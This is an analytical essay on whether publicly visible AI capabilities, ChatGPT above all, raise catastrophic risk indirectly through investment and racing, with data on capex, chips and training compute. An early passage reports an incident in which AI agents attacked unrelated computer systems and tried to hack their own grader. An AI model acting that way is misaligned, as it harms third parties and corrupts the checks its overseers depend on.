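# How Visible AI Capabilities Raise Catastrophic Risk Indirectly, Through Investment and Racing

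## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can add to the risk of a catastrophe without being able to cause one. People who study AI safety mostly ask what a system could do in the wrong hands or if its developers lost control of it. But a system that impresses investors, rival companies and governments may also lead them to put more money and effort into AI, and dangerous systems may then arrive sooner, from developers in more of a hurry. On this view, a harmless but popular chatbot might raise the risk more than an obscure research model that can help design a virus. The usual example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. The same publicity can also alarm voters and lawmakers, who may then make AI development safer, so it could raise or lower the overall risk.

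### Direct and indirect effects

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines "catastrophic" harm as harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity can recover, and "existential" harm as harm from which humanity could never fully recover. People who worry about an AI race usually have both in mind. They fear two main routes to such harm. One is loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and the developers cannot stop or correct it. The other is misuse, where people use AI to build a biological weapon, say, or to attack a power grid.

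A capability has a direct effect on risk when the harm comes from its own use or misbehaviour. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

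A capability can have indirect effects through how people respond to it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it does not appear to increase the capabilities directly relevant to risk. But it makes AI more useful, and critics objected that useful AI is profitable, which speeds up the development of dangerous AI. Christiano thought this effect was small. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models, from 2017 to 2020, had shortened timelines (estimates of when AI of a given level will exist) to powerful AI by a few days. Those few days are a pull-forward, the amount of time by which an event brings a later development closer.

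### From a visible capability to a more dangerous race

The argument that publicity raises risk has five links, and each holds only under certain conditions.

1. A capability becomes visible. People outside the field see an AI system do something and understand what they have seen. It need not be technically new, but it has to surprise them. If they already had an accurate picture of what AI could do, they have no reason to act differently.
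2. Beliefs about AI's value change. Investors, executives and officials conclude that AI will bring more profit or power than they had thought. They have to treat what they saw as evidence about the technology in general. A hit that looked like a one-off would enrich its maker and change little else.
3. Money and talent move. Companies buy more compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and they hire more researchers. For this to matter, the money has to be additional to what was coming anyway, and enough of it has to pay for better models. Fitting existing models into office software does much less to bring on dangerous ones.
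4. More developers compete, and states join in. The newcomers have to get close enough to worry the frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest level of the day.
5. Dangerous systems arrive sooner, and developers handle them with less care. Sooner, if extra spending still buys faster progress and does not just bid up the price of chips and engineers. With less care, if developers who feel a rival close behind cut back on testing or safeguards and nobody stops them.

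These claims are all about what would otherwise have happened, which makes them hard to check. Suppose investors put $5 billion into AI after a popular launch. If $4 billion of that would have come a year later anyway, because a rival was about to show the public something similar, then the launch moved $4 billion forward by a year and added only $1 billion outright. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would soon have caused the same effect.

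People disagree about how much to subtract for replaceability. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called it "a huge correction term" and suggested asking how many dollars of investment an event brings forward, and by how long. He thought ChatGPT impressed people so much because they had badly underrated what language models could already do, and that this gap was bound to close soon, probably with OpenAI's next big model. Oliver Habryka, his main critic in that exchange, gave the launch itself much more weight. Christiano traced the difference to a general disagreement about technology: he thinks fundamentals matter more, and he took Habryka to see a larger role for chance and contingency. Anyone who thinks that cheaper chips and better algorithms determine how a technology develops will see little to worry about in the chain from visible capabilities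 to investment and racing, since they would expect someone else to have impressed the public at about the same time.

An earlier date and a closer race are also separate harms, and a visible success could cause either without the other. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined both as possible effects of openness, chiefly the free publication of code and ideas. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on speed, and worried more that it would bunch competitors together. He gave the example of an advanced system that needs six months of extra work to make it safe after the rest is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a rival a month behind would have to give up the lead, perhaps to somebody less careful. A larger pool of rivals is also more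 likely to include one who will go ahead without adequate safeguards. The parallel is loose, because a visible success spreads motive rather than know-how. But if publicity does bring in serious new competitors, it could do harm by making the race closer, even if it barely brings the date forward. Habryka similarly feared that ChatGPT would increase the number of actors as well as shorten timelines.

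### From a visible capability to public concern

The opposing argument starts from the same event.

1. A capability becomes visible.
2. The public and its representatives grow concerned. They have to see a warning in what AI can do, as well as a convenience or a business opportunity.
3. Concern turns into law and safety work. Legislators pass rules, funders pay for research, and some talented people choose to work on safety. The concern has to last longer than a news cycle, and at least part of it has to attach to catastrophic risk. A law about copyright or school essays may be a good law and leave that risk where it was.
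4. Risk falls. The rules have to bind the developers who matter, including those abroad, and the research has to yield methods that developers actually adopt.

Bostrom anticipated much of this. He thought openness about what AI can do would give outsiders more foresight, help societies plan and perhaps lead to more investment in keeping AI under control. It would also show a government when and where to step in if it wanted to take over a leading project. He concluded that the effect of this openness is mixed, because in some models it also makes the race worse.

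The two chains also interfere with each other. Habryka expected regulation to be much harder in a world where both Google and Microsoft were "doubling down on AI". Another commenter in the discussion replied that very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and smaller competitors cannot. The commenter added that a sudden wave of disruptive AI products could make ordinary people more supportive of regulation and more inclined to take the extreme scenarios seriously. Both accounts were plausible in early 2023, and no one could decide between them by reasoning alone. Christiano thought that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week did no major harm and might even have been beneficial.

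### Why less time may mean less safety

The case against acceleration assumes that AI capabilities are safer if they arrive later. One reason is that developers need time for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. As Joe Carlsmith writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, "Safety progress takes time." Developers have to make each generation of AI safe enough before they build the next, and they fail if the next comes too soon. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity, expects AI systems to do a growing share of this research because human researchers are scarce and slow. Even then, he argues, the amount of time those systems have matters. More staff or compute can shorten some of the work, but researchers cannot study a fault in a model that does not exist yet, and some faults may show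 up only after months of use.

Bostrom argued that spreading ideas and code more widely might cause safety work to fall behind, even if it sped up all AI research. Safety researchers already tend to share their results, so they would gain less from further sharing than people who are making AI more capable. An investment boom could also favor capabilities work, because investors want products.

Institutions are slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature can spend that long on one statute. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay that lists governments' lack of time among the main dangers of a fast schedule, along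 with loss of control, concentrated power and mass job loss. According to the essay, a slower schedule would ease all four.

Extra time is more useful for safety work at some stages of AI development than at others, though. Amodei now wants to slow frontier development, but he thinks a slowdown made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he likens studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Christiano likewise expects most of the effective safety work to happen once systems are much closer to being dangerous.

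If they are right, the harm from a pull-forward depends on which period it shortens. Suppose models worth studying would have appeared in ten years and dangerous ones in fourteen. If an event brings both forward by a year, alignment researchers still have four years to study such models before the dangerous ones appear. If it brings only the dangerous models forward by a year, they lose one of those four years. Legislators and diplomats lose a year in both cases, unless they too would have waited for models worth studying before starting.

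There are also arguments that faster AI progress does no harm, or even helps. Christiano warned of an overhang, meaning unused potential that can later turn into a sudden jump. If people underrate AI for longer, they spend less on it now, then rush when they discover their mistake, and he expected this to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. Bostrom noted that if advanced AI came sooner and went well, it might prevent other dangers such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Both points make a delay less valuable, though neither makes it worthless.

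People disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Losing a few months to faster AI development is serious if a year or two is enough, but on Lifland's view those months are a small part of a much larger shortfall.

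### Avoiding a race in the 2010s

People who feared advanced AI were trying to avoid a race well before the public had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presented a formal model of teams that skimp on safety to finish first. An essay from the same decade, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, objected to OpenAI's existence. It argued that DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had been far enough ahead to have time to check its work, and that having a credible competitor close behind made DeepMind more dangerous too.

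OpenAI shared the general worry, writing in its 2018 charter that the last stage of development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work, before OpenAI did. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. About three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Katja Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people around her seldom considered actively slowing AI down, though the weaker rule of not speeding it up was popular among them.

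Some people with these worries ran frontier developers, and they had a reason to build impressive systems anyway. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company which leads the field can pull its rivals towards safer practices, because recruits and customers reward those practices. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

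## What happened when ChatGPT was released

### What OpenAI already offered

By November 2022 OpenAI had been selling access to its language models for more than two years. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write text of its own. GPT-3, which came out in 2020, could already summarise, translate and write a little code. But it continued whatever text it received, so a user who wanted a good answer often had to write out a few solved examples first. Most customers used an application programming interface (API), which lets developers build a model into their own software. They could also type to the model directly on a plain web page called the Playground.

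In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was easier to use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on both, using the RLHF method that Christiano had worked on. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given solved examples to copy. About 8% of the customer requests that the researchers sorted were chat, so some people were already talking to these models well before ChatGPT.

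A newer family, GPT-3.5, followed during 2022. Developers could use one of its models, text-davinci-002, for most of that year. On 28 November, two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI added text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said at the time that text-davinci-003 scored better with human raters "without being fundamentally more capable", according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*.

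### What ChatGPT added

ChatGPT was a GPT-3.5 model with further training in conversation. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue, and then applied RLHF again. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions and object to false premises. When a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit.

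It was also free, and using it took no skill beyond typing into a box.

### Why OpenAI launched it

GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, was nearly ready, and OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. But in mid-November 2022, according to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times column by Roose (2023), staff learned that they had two weeks to release a chatbot built on the older model. Some executives feared that a rival would upstage them with a chatbot before GPT-4 came out. Anthropic, for example, had built Claude that year and was holding it back. These executives also thought user feedback would help them improve GPT-4. Roose relied on anonymous sources, and OpenAI declined to comment.

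People who worked on the launch remember it as less of a race. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), they describe a debate about whether to wait for GPT-4, or at least for a more polished product. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly, and Schulman made the final call. This is compatible with the account of a race. According to an Atlantic article from November 2025, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman wanted both to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people would use the technology. If fear of a rival did tip the decision, competition was already influencing releases before ChatGPT added to it.

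OpenAI checked whether the chatbot was safe. Testers inside and outside the company tried to make it misbehave, and the kinds of unwanted answers they got were ones GPT-3.5 also gave. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk". That seems a reasonable judgement about direct effects. It doesn't address whether a hit would make rivals speed up, but that question is unlikely to have seemed pressing, because almost nobody at OpenAI expected a hit.

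OpenAI had reasons to expect little from the launch. It had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and got almost no reaction. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days. Of the roughly 50 friends and relatives who tried an early ChatGPT, about one in ten used it daily. In an internal poll, most employees guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told The New York Times that he had predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", in a history excerpted by the blog New Savanna (2023). Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to an Atlantic passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes.

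### How many people used it

ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Later in December, Brockman tweeted that it had reached two million, and Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth. Roose reports that Altman worried about a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations for the next release.

The most widely repeated estimate was that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Roose's sources inside OpenAI gave a much lower number for about the same date, more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Willison finds the lower number far more reliable, because the higher one came from Similarweb, which estimates traffic partly from data recorded by browser extensions. That seems right, although the two sources may have counted "users" differently. Either number was extraordinary, given that Instagram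 had taken nearly a year to reach 10 million. Rivals and investors could respond only to the numbers they had heard, so even an inflated estimate may have influenced them.

ChatGPT's user base kept growing long after the novelty wore off. It had 300 million weekly users by December 2024 and close to a billion by mid-2026, according to The Information.

### How rivals responded

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business, The New York Times reported on 21 December 2022. Google had reassigned several departments to develop and release AI products, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, which drew on the newspaper's account of internal memos and recordings. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said he had not used the phrase himself, but Fortune (2023) noted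 that he did not deny that someone had. Pichai also called in the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings about AI.

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which Roose put at $10 billion, ten times the size of their 2019 deal. ChatGPT's release can't fully explain the investment, because news outlets had reported talks between the two companies in October 2022, before the launch.

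On February 6, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of Bing with a chatbot that sometimes called itself Sydney and soon became notorious for hostile replies. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and after journalists pointed it out on February 8, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been punishing Google for rushing, or they may have taken the mistake as a sign that it had fallen behind, so it isn't clear whether the loss gave Google a reason to slow down or to hurry more.

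On 24 February Meta released Llama, a family of language models, to researchers, and within about two weeks someone had leaked the files online. Meta had published language models before ChatGPT, so Llama might well have appeared without it. Llama 2 followed in July, and most businesses could use it for free.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and Anthropic released Claude the same day. Two days later the Chinese search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, and Alibaba, another Chinese company, announced a chatbot in April. Baidu and several competitors opened their chatbots to the Chinese public only at the end of August, once the government had approved them.

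Pressure on Google kept growing. In April, Fortune described Google's alarm at reports that Samsung might make Bing the default search engine on its phones, which would put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk. On 20 April Google announced that it would merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. The merged laboratory built Gemini to compete with GPT-4 and released it in December 2023. By then, according to the New York Times history excerpted by New Savanna, turning AI into products had become the priority of Silicon Valley's biggest companies. The rivalry was still going in December 2025, when Altman declared his own "code red" over Gemini, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

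The first responses to ChatGPT came quickly because companies already had similar systems in their laboratories. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, so convincing that one of the company's engineers came to believe in 2022 that it was sentient, and DeepMind had recently described a chatbot called Sparrow. The first version of Bard ran on LaMDA. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". The events of early 2023 support that claim better than the broader one that ChatGPT pushed them to develop more powerful models. The merger and Gemini are stronger signs of a change in development itself.

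### Did the models change, or only what people believed about them?

Statements by ChatGPT's makers fit Christiano's view that people had underrated language models. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API "for almost a year" before ChatGPT, and Schulman said that standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) showed no substantial difference in raw ability. Some of the evidence was also public. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison that appeared the same month as ChatGPT, found that text-davinci-002 was the most accurate of all the models tested.

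In late 2022, the abilities of language models surprised specialists as well as investors and newspaper readers. That December, Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave text-davinci-003 the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. It got 50% right, where guessing would give 25% and the average human candidate gets 68%. Bommarito and Katz, who had spent thousands of hours on related tasks over two decades, wrote that they had not expected it to do nearly so well.

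Still, the models had improved a great deal since 2020. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's older and newer models the same tests under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on grade-school maths problems and on general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Available from | Maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 12.1 | 17.8 |
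| text-davinci-001 (InstructGPT) | January 2022 | 15.6 | 23.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 47.3 | 28.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | 59.4 | 38.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (a ChatGPT model) | March 2023 | 78.2 | 39.6 |

ChatGPT was far better than the GPT-3 people had tried in 2020. But by March 2022 developers already had about three quarters of the improvement in maths between GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, and the public had barely noticed. They had only about half of the improvement in general knowledge by then, so Leike's "almost a year" is a slight overstatement.

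It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT itself was more capable than the API models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six models on 21 sets of language tasks and found gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 about equal on most of them. It concluded that RLHF mainly made answers more human-like. But *AGIEval* (2023), which used real exams, found ChatGPT clearly ahead on subjects that need a lot of outside knowledge, such as biology and physics. On the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, ChatGPT scored 71% and the API model 55% when both reasoned step by step. ChatGPT did slightly worse on reading questions from the law school test. Both studies used versions from 2023, after OpenAI had updated the chatbot, so they may overstate the ability of the one released in November 2022. The maths gain in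 the last row of the table is also uncertain, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-3.5 only 57.1% on the problems used in that row.

A better objection is that ease of use is itself a kind of ability. In *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, the data company Scale AI had text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 sort 250 restaurant and shop reviews into positive, negative and neutral. Scale AI had supplied OpenAI with human feedback, so it had an interest in the result. With four solved examples in the prompt, the older model did slightly better, 91.6% to 87.2%. Without examples, the newer one was more than 30% more accurate. The older model could do the task, but only for people who knew how to prompt it. In this sense, RLHF and the dialogue training gave the rest of the public something new.

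The main changes in November 2022 were in what people believed about language models and in their ability to try one for themselves. The public and many investors learned what the models could do. OpenAI and Google already knew that, but they learned how many people wanted to use one. Google's "code red" makes much more sense as a response to ChatGPT's million sign-ups in five days than as a response to a technical surprise.

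Christiano was probably right that OpenAI's next big model would soon have corrected the old beliefs anyway. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, and OpenAI had planned chatbots to go with it. According to *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey of the field, GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam; GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth.

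## How a visible capability moves money into AI

Investors and technology companies spent far more on AI after ChatGPT than before. It is much less clear that the extra money changed the most advanced models, because their training compute grew about as fast before ChatGPT as after it.

### From a launch to a data centre

A young company such as OpenAI or Anthropic raises money by selling shares. If a launch convinces investors that AI will be very profitable, they pay more per share, and the company can raise more while giving up less ownership. Google and Microsoft have paid for most of their data centres out of profits, so they depend less on their share price. But the same launch makes their directors worry about losing customers to a rival, and they have to defend their budgets to shareholders whose expectations have also changed.

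The later steps are slower. Once a board has approved the money, the company has to find land and electricity, order chips and wait for delivery. *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A gigawatt would power roughly a million American homes. Chips for an existing building are ready much sooner. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new ones, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A developer then has to train and test a model on them.

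The big technology companies announced chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release, but most took much longer to build more data centres. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, by the investor Charles Fitzgerald, tracks their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips). Microsoft, which knew of ChatGPT's success early as OpenAI's partner, raised its capital expenditure by 45% in 2023. Amazon's cloud division and Meta cut theirs that year. Google took more than a year after its "code red" to start building noticeably faster.

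### What share prices show

Share prices react within days, so economists can look for the effect of a launch with an event study, which compares different companies' returns around that date. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated how exposed each company's workforce was to generative AI. A portfolio that bet on the most exposed companies and against the least exposed earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The gain was larger among companies that held a lot of data, and it was separate from any effect on companies whose products involve AI. The companies' later hiring and profits suggested that they were replacing labour with technology.

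Investors quickly changed their minds about who would profit from using AI, but that is different from paying to build it. An insurer whose shares rise because it may need fewer clerks has no reason to order a data centre, although it may later become a customer of a company that does.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) looked at many later releases. It used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to track weekly growth in AI use, and measured a company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with that growth. After 29 releases by leading developers, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed fifth by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for the usual drivers of share returns cut this to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The reaction to 36 releases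 by other developers was smaller. Some of the gain came before the release date, so news may have leaked, or the shares may have been rising anyway.

This exposure has little to do with being an AI company. AppLovin, which makes advertising software, had the highest exposure of any company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms, and the chip maker AMD had one of the most negative exposures. Visible progress can also lower the share prices of companies that supply AI developers. In January 2025, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sent chip shares down.

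The exposed companies also tended to do better in ordinary weeks. Borri and colleagues found that this advantage was larger when they measured exposure by use of closed frontier models rather than open ones, or by use among experienced users rather than newcomers. The advantage did not shrink when they controlled for how often people searched Google for "artificial intelligence". By 2024, investors seem to have been paying more attention to serious paid use than to public excitement. But OpenRouter attracts mainly developers and other sophisticated users, so a hit like ChatGPT would show up poorly in its data.

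Three of the economists involved later looked for a link between share prices and spending. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) found that companies one standard deviation more exposed to AI use in general increased their capital expenditure about 9% faster. After allowing for general exposure, it found no such link for exposure to AI agents in particular. The companies come from across the American economy, so the spending could be on warehouses rather than chips. A company with good prospects might also see its shares rise with AI and invest more, without either causing the other. The result fits the idea that optimism about AI leads to investment, but it is weak evidence about investment in AI itself.

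### Venture capital

Tech Brew's *AI is gobbling up a bigger slice* (2023) reported data from the research firm Crunchbase showing that AI companies received an average of about 12% of American venture funding from 2018 to 2022. In 2023 their share jumped to 26%, or about $23 billion by the time of the article.

AI's share of venture funding doubled, but total venture funding in North America had fallen by half in the first half of the year, so AI start-ups received about the same amount of money as before. ChatGPT may therefore have protected them from a slump more than it increased their funding. That would still be a real effect if investors would otherwise have cut AI funding along with everything else.

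Crunchbase's category is also very broad, including companies that use AI in property, biotechnology or finance. Crunchbase's news editor thought some firms might have begun to emphasize AI they were already using. Very little of this money may have gone to anyone training a frontier model.

### Capital expenditure

The largest sums came from established technology companies. They were already building a lot before ChatGPT, but roughly in proportion to their ordinary business. The share of revenue that Amazon's cloud division spent on capital expenditure fell gradually from 2015 to 2023, and Google's spending had been flat or falling for a few years. Totals in the Platformonomics review imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $930 billion from 2001 to the end of 2023. They spent $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025.

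*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, October 2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, which may be more than three quarters of their total spending from 2001 to 2023. In the table, Amazon's yearly changes cover only its cloud division, but its 2026 plan covers the whole company.

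| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | fell | doubled | +81% | $220 billion |
| Google | about flat | +63% | +74% | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | fell | +40% | +84% | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +45% | +83% | +56% | $170 billion |

Other measures show a similar rise. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* adds Oracle to the other four and uses their financial filings, because each company defines capital expenditure differently when it talks to investors. It found that their capital expenditure has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If that trend continued, they would spend $770 billion in 2026. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, close to the projected $155.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), these five companies accounted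 for 13% of all capital expenditure in the S&P 500 in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect 52% by 2028. The 70% figure slightly overstates the boom, since it starts in a year when Meta and Amazon's cloud division were cutting back.

ChatGPT may have started the boom in AI spending, but paying customers have sustained it. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that spending growth had been especially strong since ChatGPT's launch, which is consistent with ChatGPT having started the boom. By 2026, though, companies had much stronger reasons to build. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year and that Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of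 2026, mostly from models far more capable than any that existed in 2022.

Shareholders could still end this spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year, and its shares fell about 7% after it reported this along with disappointing earnings. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day that week, although weak growth in its search business also worried investors. Both companies still expect to spend considerably more in 2027.

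Companies also can't buy more computing capacity than suppliers have built. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so some of the extra spending is going to higher prices.

### Nvidia's chips in 2023

Chip sales clearly reflect the boom, but they are harder to interpret because Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, began selling a much more powerful chip, the H100, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia sold per quarter. The last column of the table shows the combined computing power of Nvidia's main AI chips, measured in H100s.

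| Quarter | H100s sold | All main AI chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | none | 71,000 |
| July–September 2022 | 6,000 | 74,000 |
| October–December 2022 | 32,000 | 77,000 |
| January–March 2023 | 57,000 | 92,000 |
| April–June 2023 | 151,000 | 212,000 |
| July–September 2023 | 260,000 | 343,000 |
| October–December 2023 | 422,000 | 450,000 |

Sales of computing power were nearly flat through 2022, then grew almost sixfold in a year. The rapid growth began in the spring of 2023, after both ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been released, so these figures can't separate the effects of the two.

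A better chip would have raised the total even if nobody had become more excited about AI, but the H100 also cost about twice as much as its predecessor. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, buyers spent about $2.5 billion on these chips in the last quarter of 2022 and $11.4 billion in the last quarter of 2023. Spending grew about 4.6-fold and computing power about 5.8-fold, so each dollar bought less than 30% more computing power, and most of the growth came from higher spending. The H100 itself may explain some of the extra spending, since some customers probably waited for it in late 2022 and bought in 2023. But a new chip alone is unlikely to have more than quadrupled spending in a year.

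### The trend that did not bend

The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter by all makers grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI can't yet tell a real slowdown from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with no jump after the surge of 2023. If that surge had gone straight into frontier models, a jump should have followed, perhaps a year or so later. Epoch AI checked the growth rate in 2024 by projecting growth of four and five times a year from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations. For GPT-4's release date, the projection gives between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, released nine months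 later, it gives 4 to 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵.

GPT-4 is weak evidence of ChatGPT's effect on the size of training runs, because it was nearly ready when ChatGPT came out. A better test is xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, which had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Extending the earlier trend from GPT-3 to mid-2025 gives between about 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. More than two and a half years after ChatGPT came out, the largest known training run was still no larger than expected from the earlier trend.

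Epoch AI also looked for a break in the data up to May 2024. For notable language models as a group, a steady growth rate fitted best. When the researchers added a jump to the trend line, the best-fitting date was November 2022, which is suggestive. But the plausible dates ranged from January 2018 to November 2023, and the line with a jump fitted worse than steady growth after a penalty for its extra complexity. Among the ten largest language models of the day, the only clear change was a slowdown around 2020.

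#### Perhaps the money had no effect on the frontier

The simplest explanation is that frontier developers would have trained the same models anyway, and Google is the best example. It had strong reason to speed up after its "code red", but Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that training compute for Google's top models had started to grow faster. Gemini Ultra's training compute was in line with Google's earlier trend.

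An effect could easily exist without showing up in the data, though. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable AI models released after February 2022 grew 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. A doubling of the growth rate would fit inside that range. Developers have also published less about their training since then, so estimates for the newest models are rough. And these figures count only the compute used to train each finished model. If a developer spent its new money on experiments, or on hiring people who found better training methods, its models could have improved faster without their training compute growing any faster.

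#### Perhaps the money kept the trend going

Fivefold annual growth in training compute gets more expensive each year because chips don't improve nearly fast enough to offset it. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a frontier model rises about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $5 million training run becomes a $2.6 billion one after five years. Without the excitement that followed ChatGPT, investors might have stopped paying for this growth.

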